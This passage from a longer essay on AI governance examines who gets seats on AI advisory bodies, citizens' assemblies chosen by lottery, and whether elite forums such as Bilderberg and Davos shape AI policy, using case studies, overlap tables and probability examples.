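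In the negotiations over the UN's scientific panel, developing countries got rules on nationality and region but no control over nominations. They have also asked for the basic means to use AI. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution, proposed by China, that called for help with skills, computing power and other capacity. This demand is separate from the demand for seats, and meeting one does not necessarily advance the other.

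The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 show that a change of host can shift the agenda and widen support. The first summit concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models, and 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. India hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi, the first in a developing country, and called it the AI Impact Summit. The presidents of France and Brazil attended, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration.

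India had organised the preparations around seven themes, including wider access to AI resources and the use of AI for social good, and the declaration followed them. Access to computing power was much more central to the text than it had been in 2023. India gained more influence by choosing the themes than other developing countries did by signing at the end, and a voluntary declaration that more than 80 governments can accept commits none of them to much. Still, the summit suggests that poorer countries gain more from controlling an agenda than from having extra seats at a meeting where others have set it.

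Civil society has had less success at the summits. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique for civil society to have a fuller role, gathered more than 40 signatories from several parts of the world. The version that Data Privacy Brasil published says that organisers typically listen to civil society only after the decisions, in a "tick-the-box manner". Similar appeals continued after the meeting in New Delhi. APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter*, of 2 October 2026, asks governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance and has 80 endorsers. The two organisations behind it are a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include large technology companies, so civil society and industry are not always clearly separate.

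### What it costs to use a seat

A government or charity needs money and staff to use a seat, because someone must read the drafts, usually in English, and travel to the meetings. A small country may have one official covering AI, data protection and telecommunications. When the UN panel, the AI for Good commission and the ITU's conferences all met in Geneva in the same week of July 2026, a single official had to choose among meetings that a large delegation could divide between its members.

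Visas are a further obstacle. In 2018 and 2019, Canada refused visas to a number of African researchers who were due to attend a workshop for Black scientists at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Another leading conference, ICLR, met in Kigali in 2023, so many African researchers avoided this problem. Online meetings require no visas, but participants miss the informal conversations where delegates often make deals.

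Funding can fix much of this. The IPCC has a trust fund that helps experts from developing countries attend its meetings. *Canada's AI*, a 2025 open letter from Canadian campaigners, asked for a permanent council of civil society and communities "with budget and joint accountability". Without a budget, such a council would favour people whose employers pay for their time, as the unpaid seats on the UN panel probably do.

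### Who speaks for a group

One member of an affected group can't stand in for all of it, and members may disagree. For example, a CUPE researcher served on the task force, while one of the union's Quebec locals signed the letter refusing any involvement in the process, and both could reasonably claim to speak for workers.

Groups also differ in how they authorise a spokesperson. Union members elect their leaders and can vote them out, so a union's nominee has some claim to a mandate. Many charities' boards choose their own successors, and the people the charities serve have no vote. Mansbridge also warned that people may trust a representative who resembles them so readily that they stop checking what he or she does.

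Defenders of these seats can correctly reply that nobody elected the investors on Canada's National Council either, but investors sit there to give advice. Someone who sits there on behalf of disabled Canadians claims to represent them, and has to show a mandate to do so. A committee can avoid that requirement by inviting a person for what they know about living with a disability. If it wants a representative, it should ask disabled people's own organisations to choose one.

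The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò raised a related worry in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). People who get into the room where decisions are made tend to be the most advantaged members of their group, and others in the room may defer to them as if they were typical. The worry applies to countries too, since a poor country's seat may go to a minister's cousin who has a foreign doctorate and knows little about the country's farmers. It also applies to the critics. Most of the individuals who signed the 2025 Canadian letter worked or studied at universities.

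Replacing a global elite with national ones would still change some advice. A professor in Nairobi may never have been poor, but is more likely than one in California to notice that a chatbot fails in Swahili or that a safety test assumes a reliable power supply. The argument from knowledge therefore still holds, though it is weaker. The argument from rights is weakened more, because the farmers gain no say unless they can choose or remove the person who speaks for them.

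A more practical objection is that committees would become too large. AI by All's letter lists nine kinds of group for the National Council, from labour to independent media. One seat for each would take it from 13 members to 22, before any seats for First Nations, Inuit and Métis. Discussion gets harder as a committee grows, and staff or a few members may do most of the substantive work. But several of the nine groups overlap, and one person could represent more than one. Rotating the membership, as the culture council plans to do, also lets more groups take part without making meetings longer, though members leave just as they have learned the job.

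### A seat without power

Advocates worry most about the objection that a seat can make a committee look fair without changing what it does. Sherry Arnstein, an American planner who had worked on federal urban programmes, described this pattern in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). At the level she called placation, officials put a few hand-picked residents on a board where the established members keep the majority. The residents can advise, but the majority can always outvote them, and officials can then tell the public that the community took part.

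Access Now, a digital rights organisation, concluded that it was in something like this position at the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the partnership in 2016 to bring companies together with researchers and civil society. Access Now resigned in October 2020, writing in its resignation letter that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. By then Access Now also wanted outright bans on some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of facial recognition, and a body that included companies selling the technology was unlikely to endorse them.

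The letter gives one member's judgement. Other non-profits stayed, perhaps because they found the meetings useful or thought a small influence better than none. A group that leaves can no longer see the drafts or object to them. The Canadians who rejected the national sprint gave up that chance from the start. They kept their names off the result, but the government still published its strategy in June 2026.

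## The case for elected governments and citizens chosen by lottery

Canada's government could publish its AI strategy despite protests from more than 160 signatories because Canadians had elected it and could vote it out. They cannot elect or vote out the members of an advisory council or the board of a charity. People who care most about this difference believe that authority over AI belongs to the public, but they disagree about how the public should use it. Some would leave every binding decision to elected politicians and regulators whom politicians can remove, and limit committees to giving advice. Others would choose ordinary citizens by lottery, give them time and evidence, and ask them what to do.

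### Decisions by people whom voters can remove

Voters can hold even the EU's AI Office to account, though only indirectly. The office is part of the European Commission, and the European Parliament, which voters elect every five years, can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Parliament has never done so, but the threat of dismissal helped push out Jacques Santer's Commission in 1999.

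Politicians can also demand answers between elections. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. The government had two months to respond, a kind of deadline that members of an appointed council can seldom set for a minister.

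A Dutch scandal shows both the strength and the weakness of elections. The tax authority used an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for childcare benefit fraud, particularly those with dual nationality. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) describes a single mother who had to repay €30,000 and came to rely on food banks. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a form of accountability that no committee of advisers could have provided. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office. Voters judge a government on everything at once, and the pandemic had dominated that campaign.

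Few politicians can tell whether a safety test is sound, but they can hire experts who can, as they do when licensing medicines and nuclear plants. The US Congress had its own expert staff in the Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995, so it is partly responsible for its lack of expertise. But politicians still have to choose their advisers, which raises the same question of who should sit on committees.

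Lobbyists can reach elected politicians too. Alrawi argues that industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the language of the EU's AI Act while ordinary citizens found the consultations largely inaccessible, but he does not identify a clause that the lobbyists changed. Elected governments and a directly elected parliament passed the act, so if he is right, elections did not prevent this unequal influence.

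Short terms cause a different problem. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on the day he took office. His party had promised to do so, so this was electoral accountability, but it also meant that rules for a fast-moving technology lasted less than fifteen months. Short terms also give politicians little reason to spend money on preventing a harm that may appear under a successor.

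The argument is weakest across borders. A Kenyan who uses an American chatbot cannot vote in the United States, so the US government could vote against the UN's scientific panel without answering to any Kenyan. China, whose companies make the best freely downloadable models, holds no competitive national elections. An international body of governments therefore gives some seats to people no voters chose.

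### How the lottery works

Sortition usually starts with letters to randomly chosen addresses. The organisers then draw members from the recipients who volunteer, using quotas for traits such as age and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

The organisers need quotas because volunteers differ from the general population. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 40 places, and graduates are 30 percent of the population but 60 percent of the volunteers. A simple draw would give each volunteer a 13.3 percent chance and fill about 24 places with graduates. To match the population, the organisers reserve 12 places for the 180 graduates and 28 for the 120 others. Each graduate then has a 6.7 percent chance, and each of the others has a 23.3 percent chance. The assembly becomes more representative, but a volunteer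 without a degree is three and a half times as likely as a graduate to get in.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tried to keep such inequalities as small as the quotas allow. With a single quota this is easy, since the organisers can draw the 12 graduates at random from all 180. Several quotas at once are harder. Suppose the assembly must also have 20 women and 20 men:

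| Volunteers | Number | Lopsided selection | Fairest selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate women | 60 | 0 places (0%) | 4 places (6.7%) |
| Graduate men | 120 | 12 places (10%) | 8 places (6.7%) |
| Other women | 20 | 20 places (100%) | 16 places (80%) |
| Other men | 100 | 8 places (8%) | 12 places (12%) |

Both selections meet every quota, but the lopsided one gives 60 graduate women no chance of being chosen. Older methods, which filled the places one at a time, could also leave some volunteers with almost no chance.

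The algorithm finds many sets of 40 volunteers that meet all the quotas and assigns each set a probability. A volunteer's chance of selection is the combined probability of all the sets that include him or her. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. In the example, the lowest chance cannot exceed 6.7 percent, because 180 graduates share 12 places. A computer then draws one set at random. Organisers have used Panelot, the public version, to select more than 40 assemblies, according to The Living Library, a digest of research on governance.

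Onlookers cannot easily check a draw that happens inside a computer. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) therefore proposes that organisers list possible assemblies and choose one by a public lottery in which each is equally likely.

Selection algorithms can only choose among people who volunteer. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers of a 2025 Swiss assembly on AI wrote to 7,000 addresses and found 177 people, about 2.5 percent, who were willing and free to take part. Graduates made up 49.2 percent of these volunteers. The organisers used a weighted draw, a different method from Flanigan's, which reduced the share of graduates to 37.5 percent of the 40 members. But they set no target for attitudes to AI, so people with strong feelings about it may have been overrepresented.

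### Assemblies on AI

The newest assemblies have covered AI only as part of a wider subject. A panel of about 150 EU citizens discussed democratic resilience, including technology among other topics. It finished on 21 November 2026 with 23 recommendations (AiSeek, 2026, *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience*), which the European Commission says it will use in its work. In Brussels, the regional government arranged for about 65 residents to meet in autumn 2026 and advise it on responsible digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

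In spring 2026, Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held an assembly of residents on whether and how the county government should use AI. The fullest account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) by KNKX, a public radio station whose reports on officials' use of ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly. The organisers invited thousands of residents and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. KNKX counted 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40, roughly the number the organisers had planned for. Members received $500 and free childcare for three weekends, which made it easier for working parents to attend.

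Recommendations needed 80 percent support to pass, and 35 passed. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a new oversight board to classify each system by risk. A proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace whole departments got 79 percent, so it failed by one vote if all 29 members voted.

The members presented their report to the county council on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). This recognition does not commit the council to any action. Councilmembers told KNKX that they would consider writing the recommendations into law, though one, Jared Mead, expected some to be "crazy and unimplementable".

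The Swiss assembly of November 2025 met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Its 40 members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses. No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had to reply. EPFL's AI Center described the proposals as a "working basis" for academic and political reflection.

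In Ireland, a platform for patients' organisations, scientists and industry ran a citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. The jury asked for strong legislation (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). The Irish parliament's committee on AI has since recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee had to repeat the request in June 2026, when its vice-chair, a member of a governing party, urged the government to act (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

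### Attempts at a global assembly

No global citizens' assembly on AI has met. The existing global assembly discussed climate and food security, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). In July 2026, campaigners in Geneva launched a "Citizens' Track" that would link public deliberation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and to the AI summit planned for Geneva in 2027 (Davies, 2026, *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*). By September they were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

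Companies have come closest to giving the public a say in governing AI, though they chose the questions and did not have to act on the answers. The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore records in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Meta held online forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Anthropic and a non-profit partner collected principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them, which was less biased in some respects than the standard one. But a small internal team, helped by outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, but Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks little came of it.

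Landemore still wants to start with the companies, because only they can reach a billion people quickly. Under her plan, chatbots would ask users what AI should and should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft. People from different countries would then debate it online, and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the UN, that could rewrite the text. The first stage gives up the main advantage of a lottery, because the participants would be the chatbot users who chose to answer. The companies' models would also summarise what the public thinks of the companies. Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, and relies on the later stages to correct it.

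*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives a global assembly a more specific job. They compare the race to build stronger models to a stag hunt, a game theory situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but will defect if they doubt the others. They argue that each company and country would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but needs assurance that its rivals will keep to it. Inspectors could check the models, and an assembly independent of both companies and governments could be a witness that all sides believe. For this to work, the Chinese members would have to be able to contradict their own government without fear, and officials in Washington and Beijing would have to accept that they could.

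### Who briefs the members

Most members of an assembly know little about AI when they arrive, so the people who choose the speakers have a lot of influence. At the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, a professor affiliated with the organisers, gave the opening talk and spoke again on the second day. The members later proposed lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as their first example, and they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

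That sequence looks bad, but the members might have proposed the funding anyway. In a survey before the assembly, residents of the region already trusted universities more than any other institution. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 afterwards, but people can judge whether a speaker seemed fair more easily than they can notice what he left out. Having a sceptic of public spending on AI speak on the same morning would have been a better safeguard than the rating.

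Organisers can also distort a discussion while trying to protect it. Snohomish County's executive branch kept its staff away to preserve the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people who ran the systems they were judging. Facilitators repeatedly steered members away from the environmental effects of data centres to limit the discussion to what the county controls. Several members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them in an appendix. Letting members call their own witnesses and add subjects would reduce the organisers' control, though it would take more than three weekends.

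There is also a limit to what any briefing can teach. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. For emergencies, it suggests that an assembly should set limits on official action in advance and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. This division is sensible, but the assembly would still depend on specialists to tell it what happened.

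### Members whom nobody can vote out

Supporters of sortition see it as an advantage that members never face an election. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemNext, said on the podcast Denizen that a lottery removes the need for campaign money and the lobbying that comes with it. Ariel Procaccia, who helped design the selection algorithm, observed that politicians "grow a spine" once they decide not to run again (The Living Library's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*). A company would also struggle to cultivate members in advance, because nobody knows who will be chosen, and members return to ordinary life when their service ends.

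The same freedom means that nobody can penalise a member who is careless or takes a bribe. The philosopher Cristina Lafont made a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members resemble the public when they arrive but change their minds as they learn, and everyone else is then expected to defer to conclusions they had no part in reaching. The Swiss members' warmer view of AI is a small example, because their neighbours had not heard the talks and had little reason to adopt the members' view.

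How much it matters that voters cannot remove an assembly's members depends on the assembly's power. The Snohomish assembly's members did not need to be removable because they only advised, and voters could punish the elected council that made the decisions. An assembly that could bind governments or companies would need some other check, such as a referendum or a court.

### Authorities that ignore the results

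Advice that politicians can ignore may achieve nothing. Van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, calls much public participation in AI governance window dressing, because organisers measure how many people they consulted rather than what changed as a result. He wants public oversight boards with the power to veto uses of AI. But a veto would bind people, so Lafont's objection would be much stronger against these boards than against an assembly that only advises.

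Experience outside AI suggests that what politicians commit to beforehand matters a great deal. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened a number of them. In 2021 the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their work. Irish politicians had long avoided the country's abortion ban until a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery considered it, according to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. The assembly's recommendation for change put this difficult question on the agenda. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum, which gave the decision the authority of the whole electorate.

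Short of promising a referendum, a government can promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects. Elected politicians would stay in charge, but ignoring a recommendation would be embarrassing. Neither the Swiss proposals nor the Snohomish report came with such a promise.

### Whom the public wants in charge

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for AI regulation has grown, but it remains unclear which rules people want and from whom. In the survey of 734 people that preceded the Swiss assembly, the largest share, 31 percent, said the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI. Another 17 percent chose independent bodies such as NGOs and expert committees, 8 percent chose the EU, 7 percent international organisations and 6 percent technology companies, while 27 percent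 did not know.

The answers differed when the survey asked whom people trusted to develop and use AI responsibly. Universities and research institutes led with 57 percent, followed by the Swiss authorities with 42 percent. Technology companies had 10 percent. Many respondents evidently trust scientists to behave well without wanting expert bodies to govern. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. The organisers think the subject put off people who knew little about AI, so the wider public is probably more uncertain than the respondents were.

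In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 percent of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent who trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own government to do so and 47 percent did not. Neither survey included a citizens' assembly as a possible answer.

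## Do elite forums shape AI policy?

Choosing committee members by election or lottery would give the public little control over AI if guests at private gatherings such as Bilderberg and Davos had already settled the policy. People who say that elite forums shape policy may mean that the same people attend forums and sit on committees, that guests pick up ideas at the forums, that attending helps people get appointed, or that governments change their policies because of the forums.

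Each claim needs different evidence. Guest lists can show overlap. To show that ideas spread, a researcher has to know what guests thought before and after attending. A claim about appointments needs evidence of how officials found their candidates, and a claim about policy needs evidence that a government would otherwise have acted differently.

### Bilderberg in April 2026

The 2026 Bilderberg Meeting took place in Washington from 9 to 12 April. The organisers listed 128 participants from 23 countries. The listed topics included AI, digital finance, Ukraine and the future of warfare. Six participants held senior posts at companies that build general-purpose AI models: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The officials on the list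 included the Secretary General of NATO, the chief of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office.

Bilderberg publishes no record of what its guests say. Guests follow the Chatham House Rule, under which they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Portugal Resident's *Elite Bilderberg meeting in Lisbon* reported that the organisers of the 2023 meeting would circulate a report only to people affiliated with the group. If the organisers still do this, a written account of the AI discussion exists that outsiders cannot read.

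AI has been a regular topic at Bilderberg. The agenda in Bilderberg Meetings' *69th Bilderberg Meeting* (2023) listed it first, though only because the topics were in alphabetical order. The 2024 agenda had separate entries for the state of AI and for AI safety. In 2025, the agenda included "AI, Deterrence and National Security", according to the press release reproduced in *2025 Bilderberg Meeting Participant List*.

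Governments had moved from safety to security before the organisers did, which suggests that the organisers were following policy rather than signalling where it was heading. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, four months before the guests met in Stockholm.

### Counting shared members

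Researchers measure overlap with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each organisation, and a 1 wherever the person is a member. The table below covers everyone who appears in at least two of four groups: the Bilderberg guest lists for 2023 to 2026, the US President's science council (PCAST) including its co-chairs, Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, and the US Homeland Security board of 2024.

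| Person | Bilderberg, 2023–26 | PCAST | Canada's council | Homeland Security board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sam Altman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jensen Huang | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Kratsios | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Satya Nadella | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lisa Su | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bilderberg shares three people with the Homeland Security board, which had 22 members, two with Canada's council, which has 13, and only one, Kratsios, with PCAST.

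The lists give each guest's country and post, which helps confirm that matching names refer to the same person. Agrawal appears on the 2023 list, which Ozimek reproduced in *Secretive Bilderberg Gathering Of Global Elites Kicks Off*, as an economics professor at the University of Toronto. Bengio appears on the 2024 list from Bilderberg Meetings as a professor of computer science at the University of Montreal. Counts based on these lists are minimums, because a source connected with Bilderberg told The Daily Telegraph in 2013 that the organisers left some guests off the list.

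Kyrylenko (2026), in the conservative magazine The New American, emphasized Kratsios's presence in April, writing correctly that it put the White House's technology agenda "in the same room as corporate and military power". More surprisingly, none of the 13 people whom Trump appointed in March 2026 to serve with Kratsios on PCAST appears on any of the four lists, even though 12 of them are executives or investors. Their appointments, including those of Zuckerberg, Ellison and Huang, are hard to reconcile with the view that Bilderberg is the way onto such a council.

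The total also depends on how many years a researcher includes. Patrick Pichette, another member of Canada's council, is on Bilderberg Meetings' published list for 2018, so including that year would raise the council's total from two to three. A stricter rule that counted only people who attended two years in a row would leave only Kratsios in the Bilderberg column. Most of the overlap between Bilderberg and these committees is therefore people who attended once or twice.

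### How much overlap to expect by chance

Forums and committees would share some members by chance even if attending a forum never helped anyone get a seat. Suppose a forum has 128 guests and a committee has 13 members, each group drawn at random from the same 5,000 eligible people. The chance that the first committee member wasn't a guest is 4,872 in 5,000. If that member wasn't a guest, the chance for the second is 4,871 in 4,999, and so on. Multiplying all 13 fractions gives about 0.71, so the chance of at least one shared member is about 29 percent.

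If only 500 people are eligible, the first fraction is 372 in 500, and the chance of at least one shared member rises to about 98 percent. The average number of shared members is simply 13 times 128, divided by the size of the pool:

| Eligible people | Average number of shared members | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 29% |

These pool sizes are illustrative, since nobody has a list of everyone who could serve on an AI committee. But they show why people can draw opposite conclusions from the same two lists. A critic who thinks thousands of people are qualified will find one shared name striking, while an official who thinks only a few hundred are qualified will expect about three shared names.

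Forums and committees both look for prominent people rather than choosing at random, so even an overlap well above the figures in the table might show only that they wanted the same kind of member. A fairer test would be whether, among people of similar standing, such as the heads of the largest AI companies, Bilderberg guests got committee seats more often than the others.

This test covers too few people to settle much. Altman, Amodei and Nadella had seats on the Homeland Security board, and each appears on at least one Bilderberg list. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet had a seat but appears on none of the lists. Hassabis appears on all four but had no seat, perhaps because Pichai, his boss, already had one.

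### Short paths between companies

The best-known measurement of this kind is older and covers companies in general. In *Forging a New Hegemony?* (2003), Carroll and Carson studied 350 of the world's largest companies at the end of 1996 and five policy groups: Bilderberg, the World Economic Forum, the Trilateral Commission, the International Chamber of Commerce and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. They chose 300 of the companies by size alone and added 50 from countries that would otherwise have had few or none.

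Only 622 of the companies' 6,751 directors also belonged to at least one other organisation in the study, and 400 of the 622 only connected companies within a single country. The links across borders depended on an inner circle of 105 people, 17 of whom belonged to more than one policy group. All 105 were based in Europe, North America, Japan or Australia, although the study included 40 companies from places such as South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Six of the 105 were women.

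Carroll and Carson measured how many steps separated one company from another through shared members. Through company boards alone, 32.6 percent of pairs were linked by no more than two intermediaries. Including the policy groups as intermediaries raised that figure to 72.2 percent and cut the longest chain in the network from 15 steps to nine. Japanese companies became much better connected, because they shared few directors with foreign companies but sent people to the policy groups.

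Part of this result follows from the method. Adding five large forums to any network shortens the paths through it, and social clubs with the same members would have shortened them just as much. A short path also means only that people had an opportunity to talk. The Trilateral Commission had about 350 members, and two of them could belong for years without discussing anything with each other.

The policy groups mattered much less for whether companies were connected at all. When Carroll and Carson removed them, the main network shrank only from 289 companies to 271. Most executives who could meet through a forum were already linked by some other chain of contacts. Leaders of AI companies probably need forums even less, since their companies invest in each other, buy each other's chips and hire each other's staff.

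Bilderberg has no fixed members, so Carroll and Carson counted only people who attended in both 1996 and 1997. Eighteen corporate directors met that standard, and another 21 attended in just one of those years. By the same standard, Altman's single appearance in 2023 would not make him part of the network.

Carroll and Carson also found that groups with overlapping members held different views. They classed the International Chamber of Commerce as a defender of free markets and the Business Council as a supporter of environmental regulation, yet the two shared members. They thought the overlap helped executives reach a consensus, but it also means that nobody can infer a person's opinion on regulation from the groups they belong to.

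### Do guests take ideas home?

The interviews by Richardson and colleagues suggested that newcomers to Bilderberg adjust what they say to suit the established members. The Czech political scientist Lukáš Kantor told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that private conversations outside the formal sessions are also important. He added that the number of guests has nearly doubled from around 70 in the early years, so each guest now has less time to talk to each of the others.

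*Global Elite as Transnational Capitalist Class* (Kantor, 2016), an academic review, compares four ways of describing the global elite. Liberal theorists call them a transnational network, and some feminists call them "Davos Men". Constructivists, who stress the power of ideas, would call many of them an "epistemic community", meaning specialists who share values and a policy aim. Neo-Marxists call them a transnational capitalist class, the description Kantor prefers.

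If a forum's guests are a class with common economic interests, they would largely agree without ever meeting, so their agreement does not show that the forum persuaded anyone. If they are an epistemic community, persuasion matters more, but Kantor notes that such communities also keep in touch through journals, conferences and joint research. An AI researcher can post a paper online, and rivals can read it the same day. A critic who credits a forum with spreading an idea would have to show that officials encountered it there first.

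Researchers can see more of the World Economic Forum, which broadcasts many of its Davos sessions and runs projects all year. In *How Powerful Are Transnational Elite Clubs?* (2003), the political scientist Jean-Christophe Graz argued that its power rests on a social myth, the belief that the people who matter are all there. The belief attracts powerful guests, and their presence then seems to confirm it. But Graz thought this exclusiveness limited the forum's power, because it cut the guests off from the wider society that would have to accept their ideas. It also provoked opposition, and in 2001 activists founded the World Social Forum in Brazil as a rival to Davos.

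The anthropologist Christina Garsten and the sociologist Adrienne Sörbom reached a different view after years of attending the forum's events and interviewing its staff and participants. In *Discreet Power* (2018), they argued that the forum has no authority to make decisions and so works through its participants. Its staff choose whom to invite and which problems to discuss, and participants take the forum's view of those problems back to organisations that do have authority.

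Garsten and Sörbom's fieldwork is good evidence of how the staff set an agenda, which can't be learned from guest lists. It is weaker evidence of what happened after the participants went home, because the researchers could not follow them all back to their governments and companies. Graz's argument is about that later stage, so both could be right. The forum may be good at deciding what powerful people talk about but much worse at getting the results adopted.

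The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a useful test of influence because anyone can trace it. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, made it the theme of Davos in 2016 and published a book with that title. South Korea set up a presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017, and South Africa appointed a presidential commission on it in 2019. Both dealt with AI, among other technologies. It is very unlikely that they would have had those names without Davos.

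However, the German government had been promoting a related idea since 2011 under the name "Industrie 4.0", a plan to connect factory machines to one another. Other governments could have copied the German strategy, and some might have written much the same one under another title. Schwab's phrase is therefore evidence that a forum can give governments a vocabulary, and perhaps a reason to set up a committee, but not that the forum determined what the committees recommended.

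The choice of guests also limits which ideas can spread. In 2023, Bilderberg's organisers said they invited experts from industry, finance, labour, academia and the media. By 2025, they had dropped labour from the description. Carroll and Carson found only one trade unionist among the guests in the mid-1990s. The people on the 2026 list could have had a frank and well-informed discussion of AI and jobs, but few of them would have heard about the subject from workers who had elected them as representatives.

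### Do forums help people get appointed?

Several Bilderberg participants cannot have gained their committee seats through an invitation to the meeting, because the seat, or the post that led to it, came first. Amodei joined the Homeland Security board in April 2024 and first appears on the Bilderberg list for the meeting that began on 30 May. Bengio became chair of the international assessment of AI safety after the British summit of November 2023 and first appears on the lists in 2024. Kratsios co-chairs PCAST because of his White House post, which he held before his first appearance in June 2025. Their prominence in AI policy may have led to the invitations instead.

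Canada's council most deserves a closer look. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who launched it, was a listed guest at the Bilderberg Meetings in 2018, 2023 and 2024, and an older list of their steering committee includes him. Three of the council's 13 members were guests in the same years as Carney: Pichette in 2018, Agrawal in 2023 and Bengio in 2024. Each therefore had a chance to talk to the future Prime Minister at a private meeting, and the 2023 and 2024 lists each included only four Canadians.

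This overlap shows that the three appointees share a network, but each appointment has an ordinary explanation. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world and founded Canada's best-known AI institute, so a prime minister would not need to attend Bilderberg to hear of him. Agrawal has written widely on the economics of AI and had already served on the government's task force. Pichette sits on the council ex officio, meaning that the seat comes with another post. The other ten members appear on none of these lists. To show that Bilderberg made a difference, a critic would need the list of candidates officials considered and a record of who suggested each name.

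The same few people can end up on committees even without private meetings. The sociologist Robert Merton described one reason in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which makes them more famous and widens the gap.

Something similar could easily happen with advice to governments. An official who needs an AI expert looks up who wrote the most cited papers, or who advised the last committee. Each appointment makes the next more likely, because it shows that the person can do the job and that another government trusted them. Bengio led the international safety assessment, then became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel and a member of Canada's council, and every step took place in public. Such concentration may still narrow the advice that governments hear.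 To reduce it, officials would have to consider less prominent experts, and publishing the minutes of Bilderberg would not help.

### Do forums change policy?

The clearest case of a forum changing AI policy is a set of British guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems. The government worked on them with the World Economic Forum's technology centre and published them in June 2020. Their advice to buyers included using teams with a range of skills and assessing their data before starting. The government openly credited the forum, so its influence doesn't have to be inferred from who attended its meetings. But the guidelines were advice to officials, and the forum contributed to them much as a consulting firm might have.

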